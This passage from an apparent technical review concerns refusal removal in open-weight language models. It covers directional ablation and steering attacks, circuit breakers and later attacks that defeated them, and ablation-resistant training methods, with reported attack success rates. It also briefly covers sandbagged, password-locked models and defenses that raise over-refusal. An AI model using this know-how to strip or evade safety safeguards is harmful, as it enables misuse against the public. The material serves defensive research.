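Abliterating the injected model along ŝ thus gives the attacker exactly the weights they would have got by abliterating the original. The good results against jailbreaks don't apply to this attack, because a jailbreak changes the prompt, not the weights. Abliteration also cancels conditional steering if v lies along r̂, because the steering then adds either nothing or a multiple of r̂.

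Nor does the push hide the direction from the attacker. Adding βr̂ to every request moves the harmful mean μ and the harmless mean ν equally, and their difference stays the same:

(μ + βr̂) − (ν + βr̂) = μ − ν

If the developer adds βr̂ only to harmful requests, the difference becomes r + βr̂, which points the same way as r but is longer. An attacker with a poor estimate of the direction would leave some of the push in place. If the estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true direction, about 31% of the push remains.

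Restoring refusal after an ablation is harder because ablation sets every activation's component along r̂ to zero, whatever the request. Adding βr̂ then sets every component to β, so a model whose refusal depends only on this component will treat all requests alike.

The two-number model, with its threshold of 1.5 and refusal vector r = (2.5, 0), illustrates both steps. The table includes the original two requests, a disguised harmful request at (1.2, 2), and a harmless but suspicious-sounding one at (1, 2). The developer first adds (0.8, 0), then the attacker ablates the refusal direction, and finally someone tries to repair the ablated model by adding r.

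| Request | Original | Developer adds (0.8, 0) | Attacker ablates | Someone adds r back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | (3, 2), refuses | (3.8, 2), refuses | (0, 2), complies | (2.5, 2), refuses |
| Disguised harmful | (1.2, 2), complies | (2, 2), refuses | (0, 2), complies | (2.5, 2), refuses |
| Suspicious but harmless | (1, 2), complies | (1.8, 2), refuses | (0, 2), complies | (2.5, 2), refuses |
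| Everyday harmless | (0.5, 2), complies | (1.3, 2), complies | (0, 2), complies | (2.5, 2), refuses |

The developer's addition is useful because it makes the model refuse the disguised request and still answer the everyday one, though the model also refuses the suspicious-sounding one. It works because the four requests still have different first numbers. Ablation makes those numbers the same, so no strength of addition can separate the requests afterward. The model then complies with all four when up to 1.5 is added and refuses all four when more is added.

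In each matrix W, ablation deletes only a single row of numbers, r̂ᵀW, which determined how much W wrote along r̂ for each input. But W + r̂uᵀ becomes the same matrix after ablation for any row uᵀ, so the ablated weights alone aren't enough to recover the deleted row.

An attacker and a defender can each override the other by editing last. The attacker gets a model that answers everything and otherwise works as before, while a defender who adds the vector back gets a model that refuses everything. The defender's result is worse because of the defender's goal as well as the algebra, since adding a fixed vector would be enough if the goal were to refuse every request.

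### What the cancellation does not cover

Ablating r̂ removes only one direction. If the developer adds a vector v that only partly overlaps with r̂, ablation leaves v − (r̂ᵀv)r̂, the part perpendicular to r̂. Wollschläger and colleagues' evidence for several independent refusal directions suggests that this remainder could still cause some refusal. An attacker could look for the additional directions and ablate them too, so adding v makes the attacker search longer but doesn't provide lasting protection.

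*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* indicates that harmfulness may also have its own representation. We can add a third number to the two-number model that is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. Ablating the first number gives (0, 2, 1) for a harmful request and (0, 2, 0) for a harmless one, which still differ in the third number. Adding r only when the third number exceeds 0.5 changes the harmful request to (2.5, 2, 1), which the model refuses, and leaves the harmless one at (0, 2, 0), which it answers. This repair, a form of conditional steering, restores selective refusal. Hermes 2 Pro is a partial real example, because its activations distinguished harmful requests that it mostly didn't refuse. But ablation wasn't the reason it didn't refuse them, so it doesn't establish that the repair works on ablated models.

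The deleted information also still exists in any copy of the original weights, which people can usually download again if the model is a popular open-weight one. They can also train an ablated model to refuse, since the argument rules out only repairs that add a fixed vector. Neither option helps the developer against an attacker, who doesn't want to repair the model.

### Losing refusal by accident

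People steer models for many purposes unrelated to refusal. If these edits often weaken refusal and seldom strengthen it, then removing refusal is also easier in the sense that it can happen by accident.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested the extreme case of steering in random directions, using 100 harmful requests and models from families including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon 3. Random steering raised compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the request. The later abstract for the ICLR conference gives a lower range, 1% to 13%. The first version also reported that steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, which stand for recognizable concepts, raised compliance 2 to 4 percentage points more than random steering did, while the later version reports that the two are comparable.

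One of the most damaging features in the first version represented "brand identity", and steering with it led Llama 3.1 8B to comply with 49 of the 100 requests. A feature that made a model comply with one request usually failed on others, even in the same category of harm. An operator would therefore learn little about a feature's safety from its label or from a handful of test requests. Korznikov and colleagues also combined random vectors into a deliberate attack, which raised Falcon3-7B's compliance from 5.7% to 63.4% but had much less effect on Qwen2.5-32B.

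These results establish that steering sometimes weakens safety by accident, but they can't show that this happens more often than accidental strengthening. The unsteered models complied with none of the requests, so compliance could only stay at zero or rise, and a vector that strengthened refusal would have appeared to have no effect.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) used a setting in which refusal could increase or decrease. They steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters toward traits such as sycophancy, openness and hallucination, and measured attack success with and without two simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait, attack success rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the changes were usually under 15 points. In one exception, steering Qwen2.5 14B toward "self-awareness" raised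 attack success from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%.

The size of the change varied greatly between models. The table gives the average absolute change under one of the jailbreaks, across all traits and strengths. The last column gives the same average after the researchers removed each steering vector's component along the refusal direction.

| Model | Average change in attack success (points) | Average change without the refusal component (points) |
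|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.7 | 10.2 |

Li and colleagues attribute the changes in attack success to overlap between the steering vectors and the refusal direction. Attack success rose with vectors that pointed partly against this direction and fell with vectors that pointed partly along it. In every model except the smallest, this overlap accounted for at least 85% of the differences between steering vectors under the same jailbreak. But deleting the overlapping component usually reduced the changes by only 15% to 25%. They suggest that the vectors also overlap with other safety directions, or that later layers restore the deleted component.

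Overlap with the refusal direction is a poor explanation for why random vectors weaken refusal. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Random steering therefore changes activations very little along the refusal direction at the point where the vector is added. It probably weakens refusal by disturbing the computation more generally, which would also fit how poorly the effect carries over from one request to another.

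Judging by the largest changes in Li and colleagues' experiment, steering seems to increase safety about as easily as it reduces it. Counting how often each happens would not be informative, because reversing a steering vector tends to reverse its effect, and the choice to define a trait as openness or as its opposite is arbitrary. But the gains in safety were not selective. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered attack success and sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models. The vector for self-awareness raised attack success and reduced those refusals. Steering can therefore accidentally produce the more compliant model an attacker wants, but the accidental gains in refusal came with over-refusal that a developer would have to fix.

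The edits people choose may also make safety easier to lose than to gain. *Steering Externalities* (2026) examines steering toward two ordinary goals, answering more harmless requests and producing output in JSON, a standard data format. Steering toward either goal raised attack success on the three models tested, and jailbreaks amplified the increase. In *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark covering three models, steering to suppress refusal also often worsened commonsense moral judgment, by up to 26%. Operators who steer for helpfulness or cooperation are more likely to weaken refusal than to strengthen it. They are also less likely to notice weakened refusal than over-refusal, because ordinary users soon run into over-refusal, while weakened refusal stays hidden until someone makes a harmful request.

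## Circuit breakers: disrupting the representations behind harmful output

The defenses described so far all strengthen refusal, so an attacker who removes refusal gets past them. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) targeted the internal states that a model passes through while it writes harmful text, leaving the earlier decision to refuse unchanged. When the method works as intended, a model whose refusal has been removed starts to answer and then produces meaningless output. They call the general idea circuit breaking, and the version they tested most is representation rerouting.

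### How representation rerouting works

The training uses two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests with harmful answers, which the researchers generated with a model that doesn't refuse. They discarded examples that closely resembled their test benchmark. The retain set contains text that the model should keep processing as before, including ordinary instructional conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

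Models that already refuse well need a different mix of training data. When Llama-3 8B refuses a request, it never enters the states that produce a harmful answer, so training can't alter them. The researchers therefore deleted the harmful requests and kept the answers, so the model starts partway through a harmful reply, with no request to refuse. This lowered the average success rate across six kinds of attack from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added refusals to the retain set to protect the model's existing refusal mechanism. Leaving the refusals out lowered the rate further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable.

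Training compares a frozen copy of the original model with a second copy whose weights are changing. Let h be the original model's activation on a piece of harmful text and h′ the changing model's activation on the same text. The rerouting loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L₁ = ReLU(cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (|h||h′|)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The loss starts at 1, because the two copies start out identical, and reaches 0 once the new activation is perpendicular to the old one. Suppose the original activation is (3, 4):

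| New activation | Cosine similarity | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

Without ReLU, training would keep pushing past the perpendicular toward (−3, −4), which lies on the same line as the original.

On text from the retain set, the researchers use the distance between the old and new activations:

L₂ = |h − h′|

This retain loss penalizes any change at all, including a change in length, whereas the rerouting loss depends only on direction. The total loss at step t of T is

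L = α(1 − t/2T) L₁ + α(t/2T) L₂

where α sets the overall scale. At the start, all the weight is on rerouting. Halfway through, the split is three quarters to one quarter, and at the end the two losses count equally. The model first learns to disrupt harmful states and then comes under growing pressure to leave everything else as it was.

Installing selective refusal means producing a particular behavior on particular inputs. Rerouting is less demanding because it only has to disrupt the harmful computation. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every direction is close to perpendicular to the original representation, and almost any of them will do. This gives the defense some of the advantage that attackers have when they remove refusal. The disruption still has to be selective, which is the purpose of the retain set.

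Zou and colleagues also tried moving harmful states toward random vectors. On Llama-3 8B, two of these variants failed to train, and a third left average attack success at 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral 7B, random targets gave lower attack success than the cosine loss but reduced capability more.

The rerouting loss can reach zero while the original information remains recoverable. For example, rotating the activation (3, 4) by a right angle gives (4, −3), and rotating it back recovers the original exactly. Directional ablation, in contrast, deletes information. After rerouting, the harmful content is no longer where later layers used to read it, but it may still be present in another form.

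To check that the method worked as intended, the researchers started the model's reply with harmful text and compared activations with and without circuit breakers. In most of their examples, the activations diverged sharply while the model was still processing the supplied text. When the researchers disguised a key term, the activations diverged only after the model began generating its own text. The norms of the rerouted activations also often grew much larger, which the rerouting loss does not prevent.

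### Results on text, images and agents

Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B on harmful requests from HarmBench, both with no attack and under nine attacks. They used a classifier to judge the replies and checked its judgments by hand. Some attacks change only the wording of the request, for example by adding an optimized nonsense string or having another language model repeatedly revise the prompt. Others need more access to the model. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. An embedding attack directly optimizes the vectors that the model receives as input. The representation-space attack adds directions to the model's activations as it runs, so it is a form of steering against refusal.

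The table gives attack success rates in percent, except for the last row, which gives MT-Bench scores for conversational answers out of 10. The adversarially trained Mistral had learned to withstand the optimized-string attack.

| Test | Llama-3 8B: before → after | Mistral 7B: before → after | Adversarially trained Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 12.4 → 1.2 | 57.8 → 4.9 | 16.5 |
| Optimized string | 44.5 → 2.5 | 88.7 → 11.2 | 7.8 |
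| Prompt revised by another model | 18.7 → 7.5 | 69.5 → 23.3 | 59.9 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 → 3.3 | 95.0 → 4.9 | 46.9 |
| Input embeddings | 80.4 → 9.6 | 92.1 → 15.7 | 46.3 |
| Representation space | 91.2 → 8.7 | 73.7 → 6.2 | 30.7 |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1 → 3.8 | 76.7 → 9.8 | 31.7 |
| MT-Bench score | 8.05 → 8.00 | 7.60 → 7.53 | 6.00 |

Adversarial training did better than circuit breaking against the attack used in its training, but much worse against most of the others. The difference in MT-Bench scores probably exaggerates how much it hurt performance. A fall from 7.60 to 6.00 would be 21%, but Zou and colleagues put the loss from adversarial training at a little over 8%. The adversarially trained model had also gone through simpler fine-tuning than the standard Mistral, which may explain some of the difference.

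For Llama-3 8B, more than two thirds of the fall in the average comes from the prefilling, embedding and representation-space attacks, which an attacker cannot carry out by typing into an ordinary chat window. The unmodified model already resisted most attacks that used readable text, so the defense had less room to improve on those.

With circuit breakers, the average score over six standard benchmarks went from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama-3 8B and stayed at 65.4 for Mistral 7B. The largest loss was about 2 points, on a test of commonsense sentence completion. TruthfulQA scores had fallen when researchers ablated refusal and risen when they injected it. Here they barely changed, as one would expect from a method that leaves refusal alone.

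Circuit breakers also worked outside plain text. In a model that accepts images, an attack using altered pictures succeeded on 91.0% of harmful requests before training and 14.3% afterwards. A prompt instructing the model to be safe gave no protection against the same attack. Researchers also tested an AI agent that can send messages and call other software tools. When they forced it to begin a harmful action, it complied 82% of the time before training and 14% afterwards.

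### The cost in harmless requests

To measure over-refusal, Zou and colleagues used 500 harmless requests that people had sent to a chatbot. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3 8B and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral 7B. The adversarially trained Mistral refused 10.6% of these requests, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6%.

*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a short re-test by the research group Confirm Labs, found that circuit breakers raised Llama-3 8B's refusal rate from 4% to 38.5% on a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The test on ordinary chat requests was unlikely to detect this change. The researchers argued that the easiest way to make a model harder to attack is to make it refuse more readily, and that this might explain part of the reported gain. They still called the method a major step forward. One commenter doubted that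 refusing a suspiciously worded request counts as a flaw, and for a developer worried mainly about catastrophic misuse, it may not. But refusing 38.5% of these harmless requests is far from the selective behavior that the retain set was meant to preserve.

If circuit breaking partly works by recognizing harm, a simpler detector might do as well. Zou and colleagues used the same data to train small classifiers, known as probes, to recognize harmful states, and stopped the reply when a probe detected one. They set the threshold so that over-refusal on chat requests roughly matched that of circuit breaking. Across five tests on Llama-3 8B, average attack success was 32.6% with no defense, 6.8% with the better probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. Detection therefore accounts for much of the protection, although the comparison favors the probe because the attacks were not designed to deceive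 it. A probe also runs alongside the model, so anyone with the weights can leave it out, whereas rerouting is part of how the altered model computes its answers.

### Is the method independent of the attack?

Zou and colleagues presented circuit breaking as a defense against jailbreaks, including an attack they had published the previous July. Adversarial training prepares a model for known attacks, and attackers respond with new ones. Circuit breaking was meant to end this cycle. They argued that a model has to pass through the states that represent a harmful answer in order to produce it, whatever the attack. A developer who disrupts those states doesn't need to anticipate the attack, so the researchers called the method "attack-agnostic".

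Even on this argument, the training data must cover the harmful content. Zou and colleagues tested this by training separate versions of Llama-3 8B on one category of harm each. The version trained only on cybercrime had an average attack success rate of 4.4% on cybercrime, but 80.1% on misinformation and 51.2% on chemical and biological harm. The version trained on a broad category of harmful content transferred better, with attack success rates of 15.8% on misinformation and 20.6% on chemical and biological harm. Developers thus have to list every kind of output they want to prevent, instead of every attack. That list is probably shorter, but omitting a category can leave the model vulnerable to attacks in it.

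The argument also holds only if the states disrupted in training are the only ones from which a model can produce the harmful answer. The rerouting loss alters activations on the texts in the circuit-breaker set, and the method depends on that change carrying over to similar states. An attacker may find an input that produces the same answer from states the training didn't reach, or one that doesn't trigger the disruption. The reported success rates of 9.6% and 15.7% for the embedding attack looked like strong evidence against this possibility, since Zou and colleagues treated attacks on embeddings and representations as proxies for a worst case.

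Within about two months, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) raised the success rate of embedding attacks to 100% on both models in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, which acknowledged the original researchers' help. Zou and colleagues nevertheless kept their original figures and their claim that the defense is independent of the attack in the version published at NeurIPS later that year, and did not discuss the re-evaluation in the main text.

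An attack this strong also succeeds against an undefended model, so the result doesn't show that circuit breakers are useless. If the embedding attack's success rate is set to 100% for Llama-3 8B both with and without the defense, the average success rate across attacks is about 40% without the defense and 13% with it, instead of the reported 38.1% and 3.8%. By this rough calculation, the defense still helps a great deal, but attacks on the defended model succeed more than three times as often as reported.

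The claim of independence is weakened more. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) explains that an attacker under no constraints can usually defeat any defense. Earlier research on image classifiers used such attacks mainly to check the evaluation. If a defense appeared to survive one, the attack was probably too weak or the defense relied on obscurity. By that standard, an attack success rate of 9.6% should have raised doubts about the test. The paper adds that this check is harder to apply to language models, where even unconstrained attacks often need considerable manual effort to succeed.

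Users of a hosted model can't run embedding attacks, so text attacks matter more there. In *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed a text attack on the unprotected Llama-3 that had a 25% success rate against a circuit-breaker model, compared with 2.5% for the earlier optimized-string attack. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* also reports text attacks that succeeded where the original ones had failed. Zou and colleagues had combined circuit breakers with other controls in a model called Cygnet, which resisted every text attack in their tests. According to a comment in the same discussion, someone jailbroke it within three hours.

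People who accept these results can still disagree about what they mean. In the discussion of the re-test, one side held that a defense should be judged by its worst case, so a single reliable attack is informative. The other side cared about how much more work an attacker has to do, and considered even a fourfold increase in attempts per success a very strong result. The second standard is more relevant for comparing effort, though few of the experiments measured it. John Hughes offers some evidence from attacks that resubmit a request in many variations until one succeeds. Circuit breaking lowered the initial success rate and also seemed to slow its growth somewhat as attempts accumulated, whereas adversarial training, in an earlier experiment, had only lowered the initial rate.

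### Hostile inputs and changed weights

Adding circuit breakers takes little compute. Zou and colleagues trained each model for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one data-center graphics processor. Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B to remove refusal in about ten minutes on one processor, so the computing time is of the same order for models of this size. The data requirements are also similar, because both methods need harmful answers to train on. Ablation takes fewer resources than either method.

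These 20 minutes of training made the models more resistant to hostile inputs, but the original experiments did not test whether that resistance persists after fine-tuning or permanent weight edits. The closest test was the representation-space attack, which changes activations while the model runs. Its success rate on Llama-3 8B fell from 91.2% to 8.7%.

Rerouting withstands ablation partly because the change it makes depends on the text, whereas the safety edits that ablation cancels add a multiple of a fixed vector. Rerouting takes effect when the model starts to represent a harmful answer, as it does after an attacker has suppressed refusal, so an edit aimed only at refusal leaves rerouting in place. But rerouting is also a learned behavior stored in the weights, and an attacker who can retrain those weights can target it.

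*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests something similar on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. On a model with only this password lock, a fixed edit to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden performance. After the researchers added representation rerouting, the same edit recovered −11% (slightly worse than no edit), and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. They say this is because rerouting acts again every time the model processes a token, so it disrupts the result of any fixed edit made earlier in the computation.

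Yet the model still had the ability, since its accuracy with the password stayed within 0.04 of the level it could reach without any lock. The researchers had stored the rerouting in an adapter, a small set of additional weights trained while the original weights stay fixed, and switching the adapter off returned the model to its earlier state. The experiment covered multiple-choice questions and four training runs, so it provides little evidence about how long circuit breakers would keep a model from writing harmful text. The result is consistent with the geometry of the rerouting loss, which moves information without requiring its deletion.

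Resistance to one kind of attack does not guarantee resistance to the other. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes the opposite case, a defense trained to resist fine-tuning but not jailbreaks. Circuit breaking does seem to offer some resistance to both, since *Deep Ignorance* cites earlier benchmarking in which it was the most tamper-resistant method available. However, that result only ranks it against other defenses, and the effort needed to make the behavior last depends on how much retraining it survives.

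Zou and colleagues also trained their circuit breakers as an adapter. A developer can merge an adapter into the main weights before release, so attackers have no separate part to switch off and must retrain the model. This helps only if the unprotected weights stay private. Meta and Mistral had already published the original weights of Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, so anyone who wanted these models without circuit breakers could download them.

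## Training refusal to survive the removal of its direction

Directional ablation removes the refusal direction no matter how much of it a developer adds, so a defense against it has to change how the model produces refusal. Some researchers train the model to refuse while the direction is missing. Others corrupt the attacker's estimate of the direction. One defense lets the attacker remove refusal but makes the resulting answers unreliable. Like circuit breakers, these defenses help only if the unprotected weights stay private.

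### Refusing while the direction is missing

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) and DeepRefusal ablate the refusal direction during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies a wider range of harmful changes to the activations. Abu Shairah and colleagues proposed extended refusal, which trains the model to spread its refusal over a longer reply instead of concentrating it at the start. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) surveyed the original tests of such defenses and found that each defense had been tested against at most one kind of ablation.

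Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that models hardened against harmful fine-tuning could still lose their refusal to ablation. They responded with abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which runs the attack inside the training loop. At each step, they compute a refusal direction at every layer, try ablating each one, and keep the ablation that makes a set of harmful answers y⁻ most probable. They then adjust the weights to make those answers less probable in the ablated model, while keeping acceptable text y⁺ probable in the unedited model. Apart from a small constant inside the logarithm, the loss is

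L = −γ₁ log CE(ablated model, y⁻) + γ₂ CE(unedited model, y⁺)

CE is cross-entropy, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. The coefficients γ₁ and γ₂ set the balance between the two goals. With γ₁ = 1, raising the cross-entropy of the harmful answers from 1 to 2 lowers the loss by 0.69. Raising it from 4 to 8 lowers the loss by the same amount, so each further increase matters less as the answers become less probable. Kuo and colleagues compute the gradient for the first term at the ablated weights but apply it to the original weights, which the developer will release.

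ART made ablation less effective but did not stop it. On Gemma 3 1B, ablation's attack success rate fell from 93% to 49%. When the attacker also wrote the opening words of the reply, the rate fell from 96% to 67%. The model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none. On Llama 3.1 8B, ablation's success rate fell from 99% to 65%.

The loss makes harmful answers improbable without specifying what the ablated model should write instead. This may explain why, after Brugere and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B with ART, at least 163 of its replies to 500 harmful requests were evasive, typically stating that it did not understand. When the researchers followed up on these replies by telling it to continue or repeating the request, it produced no harmful content. But the model also evaded harmless questions, including one about writing a provocative blog headline.

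ReFAT and LAT do better against the attack they resemble than against others. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) tested both on Llama-3 8B in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, while evaluating their own defense. The automated attack in the table tries 200 ablations and keeps the most successful one.

| Defense | Success of standard ablation | Success of automated attack | Harmless but suspicious-sounding requests answered |
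|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| LAT | 6.8% | 82.3% | 20.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| Decoy directions | 1.8% | 18.0% | 91.6% |

ReFAT and LAT nearly stopped standard ablation but did almost nothing against the automated attack. Both methods, especially LAT, also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Circuit breakers, which disrupt the internal states behind a harmful answer instead of reinforcing refusal, were more robust here than either method, although this result does not hold for every model.

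### Corrupting the attacker's estimate

Training refusal to survive one ablation still leaves the attacker with a usable direction to measure. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, tries to disguise the direction by editing the weights. Suppose a matrix W turns an input z into y = Wz, and y has a component along the refusal direction r̂. In its simplest form, the edit is

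W′ = W + (a − r̂) r̂ᵀW

where a is a random vector called an alias. The output then changes from y to

y′ = y − r̂(r̂ᵀy) + a(r̂ᵀy)

The first two terms are an ordinary directional ablation, and the third adds the deleted value back along the alias, a. For example, if r̂ is (1, 0, 0) and a is (0, 0, 1), the output (3, 2, 0) becomes (0, 2, 3). Truong also adjusts the matrices that later read the residual stream so that they respond to the aliased signal approximately as they did to the original. The model can therefore still refuse, but the original signal no longer appears in the attacker's measurements.

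Truong recomputed the refusal direction on each defended model before ablating it, then scored how strongly the model still leaned toward refusing. After ablation, Llama-3 8B scored 5.7 undefended and 7.8 with aliases, compared with 10.0 for the original model before any attack. On Gemma-2 9B, aliases raised the score after ablation from −16.0 to −1.3, still far below the original 7.1. Aliases also cut Gemma's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 56.2% to 33.6%, while Llama lost only 1.4 points.

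Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal signal where it is and add a larger, misleading one. They repurpose a few neurons that contribute little to the model's output. Each neuron reads the activation's component c along the refusal direction and writes along a decoy direction perpendicular to it. The amount it writes is

s β c² σ(βc)

where s and β are constants and σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Take the two-number model from earlier, in which a typical harmful request has c = 3 and a typical harmless one has c = 0.5. With s = β = 1, the neuron writes about 8.6 for the harmful request and about 0.2 for the harmless one. The two averages then differ by 8.4 along the decoy but only 2.5 along the refusal direction, so the attacker's difference of means points mostly toward the decoy.

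The order of the layers probably matters, because a misleading estimate does not by itself explain why refusal survives. Ablating the full difference between two averages makes them equal at that layer, with or without a decoy. An attacker who measures every layer before ablating any removes the decoy signal early in the model. The directions measured for later layers still point mostly toward the decoy, so ablating them misses much of the refusal signal that those layers add. This would fit Muhamed and colleagues' finding that, in models where a few layers control refusal, the decoys have to come before those layers.

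Muhamed and colleagues choose the decoy directions by simulating the attack and penalizing any change it makes to the model's output. Other terms in the loss preserve refusals and keep harmless replies close to the original. On Llama-3 8B, standard ablation succeeded 72.3% of the time against random decoys and 1.8% against optimized ones. Its success rate also stayed below 10% on five other model families. One optimization run takes about two minutes on a single data-center GPU, although each new model needs a search over settings.

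The decoys worked much less well when the attacker repeated the ablation for up to eight rounds, measuring the difference again each time to find a new direction. The attack's highest success rate over the rounds was 65% with decoys, 60% with ReFAT and 75% with circuit breakers. The ReFAT figure makes that defense look better than it was, because the attack left the model barely able to hold a conversation. Its score for conversational answers fell from 7.37 out of 10 to 2.46 after one round, while the score of the model with decoys never fell below 5.82.

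### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

INSEP, the defense that Brugere and colleagues propose, reduces the difference that the attacker measures. For each request, let p be the position of its activation along the current refusal direction, so p = h · r̂ for an activation h. The separability ratio is

d = (average p of harmful requests − average p of harmless requests)² / (variance of p for harmful requests + variance of p for harmless requests)

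Suppose three harmful requests lie at 2, 3 and 4 along the direction, and three harmless ones at 0, 0.5 and 1. The averages are 3 and 0.5 and the variances are 0.67 and 0.17, so d = 6.25 / 0.83 = 7.5. If training moves the harmful requests to 0, 1 and 2 and the harmless ones to −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, d falls to 0.25 / 1.33 = 0.19, and the two groups overlap. Halving every position divides the top and bottom of the ratio by four, so the model cannot lower d just by shrinking its activations.

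At each training step, Brugere and colleagues take 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and select the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart. They then train a small adapter to make those requests harder to separate, recomputing r̂ each time as an attacker would after the model changed. They also paraphrase the harmful requests and translate them into another language and back, because the overlap between harmful and harmless requests has to extend to requests the attacker chooses.

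A model could satisfy this objective by losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, and its ability to refuse selectively along with it. The full loss therefore includes three terms that preserve behavior:

L = λ₁ d/d₀ + λ₂R + λ₃C + λ₄P

Here d₀ is the separability before training, and the λ values set the weight of each term. R is low when the model still gives the original model's refusals to harmful requests, and C is low when it still gives the original's answers to harmless ones. P is low when the model refuses even if its reply starts with a compliant opening that someone else wrote. The researchers leave out cases where the original model complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one, so training doesn't reinforce those mistakes.

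On Llama 3.2 1B, 150 training steps reduced the gap between the two averages from 2.13 to 0.09 and widened the spread within each group from 0.39 to 1.33. In another measurement, a random harmful request ranked above a random harmless one along the estimated direction 99.7% of the time before training and 48.8% afterward, which is close to chance.

The model still distinguished the requests. A different linear direction, computed using the spread of the activations, ranked them correctly 99.9% of the time. Ablating that direction produced almost no harmful answers from the defended model, and in the original model it removed less refusal than ablating the ordinary difference of means. Brugere and colleagues note that the same direction separates the requests at the first layer, before the model has processed them much, so it probably reflects their content and not the decision to refuse.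 They infer that refusal in the defended model depends on some structure that ablating the estimated direction cannot remove.

Leaving out parts of the loss shows how much each contributes. On Qwen2.5 7B, standard ablation produced an average harm score of 0.801 with no defense and 0.052 with the full method. The score was 0.381 without the separability term, 0.263 without the term for refusals and 0.270 without the term for compliant openings. Training on refusals, ordinary answers and compliant openings alone, without the separability term or the selection of hard cases, gave a score of 0.430, a reduction of almost half compared with no defense. Dropping the term for ordinary answers gave a lower score than the full method, 0.030, but the resulting models directly answered only 58% of the questions in the test.

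### Comparing seven defenses

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defenses on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The six were ART, ReFAT, LAT, refusal aliases, circuit breakers and Booster, which defends against harmful fine-tuning. They trained each defense three times per model and tested the resulting models against five attacks. Four edit the weights: standard ablation, Marshall and colleagues' corrected version, ablation of several local directions, and an automated search over ablations. The fifth, prefilling, instead writes a compliant opening for the reply. A classifier gave each reply a StrongREJECT score, which the researchers call its harm.

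Harm alone can make a broken model look safe, because a model that produces gibberish, changes the subject or refuses everything scores close to zero. Meaningless output after an attack is no problem for a developer, and circuit breakers aim for it. But the developer also has to release the model to ordinary users, who need coherent and relevant answers. Brugere and colleagues therefore combine harm with other measures:

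composite = (1 − harm) × lowest behavior score × share of MMLU accuracy kept

The behavior scores are the share of replies that are coherent, the share that directly address the question, and the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model doesn't refuse. Using the lowest of the three prevents a good result on one from hiding a failure on another. The last factor cannot exceed 1, so a defense earns nothing for raising MMLU scores. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B:

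| Defense | Harm after standard ablation | Average harm, five attacks | Harm under strongest attack | Lowest behavior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.075 | 0.171 | 0.936 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.041 | 0.063 | 0.117 | 0.527 |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.351 | 0.598 | 0.942 |
| LAT | 0.608 | 0.355 | 0.862 | 0.833 |
| Booster | 0.432 | 0.382 | 0.770 | 0.949 |
| None | 0.801 | 0.504 | 0.847 | 0.949 |
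| Circuit breakers | 0.797 | 0.517 | 0.909 | 0.950 |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.696 | 0.847 | 0.961 |

The model with refusal aliases had the lowest harm score, but barely half of its replies addressed the question, and it kept only 85% of the original MMLU accuracy. Its composite score is therefore (1 − 0.063) × 0.527 × 0.85 = 0.42, lower than the undefended model's 0.47. INSEP's is 0.925 × 0.936 × 1 = 0.87. Other models showed similar failures. LAT reduced average harm on Llama 3.2 1B to 0.003, but the model refused more than 85% of harmless requests. The Gemma-2 2B model with refusal aliases directly addressed only 17% of questions.

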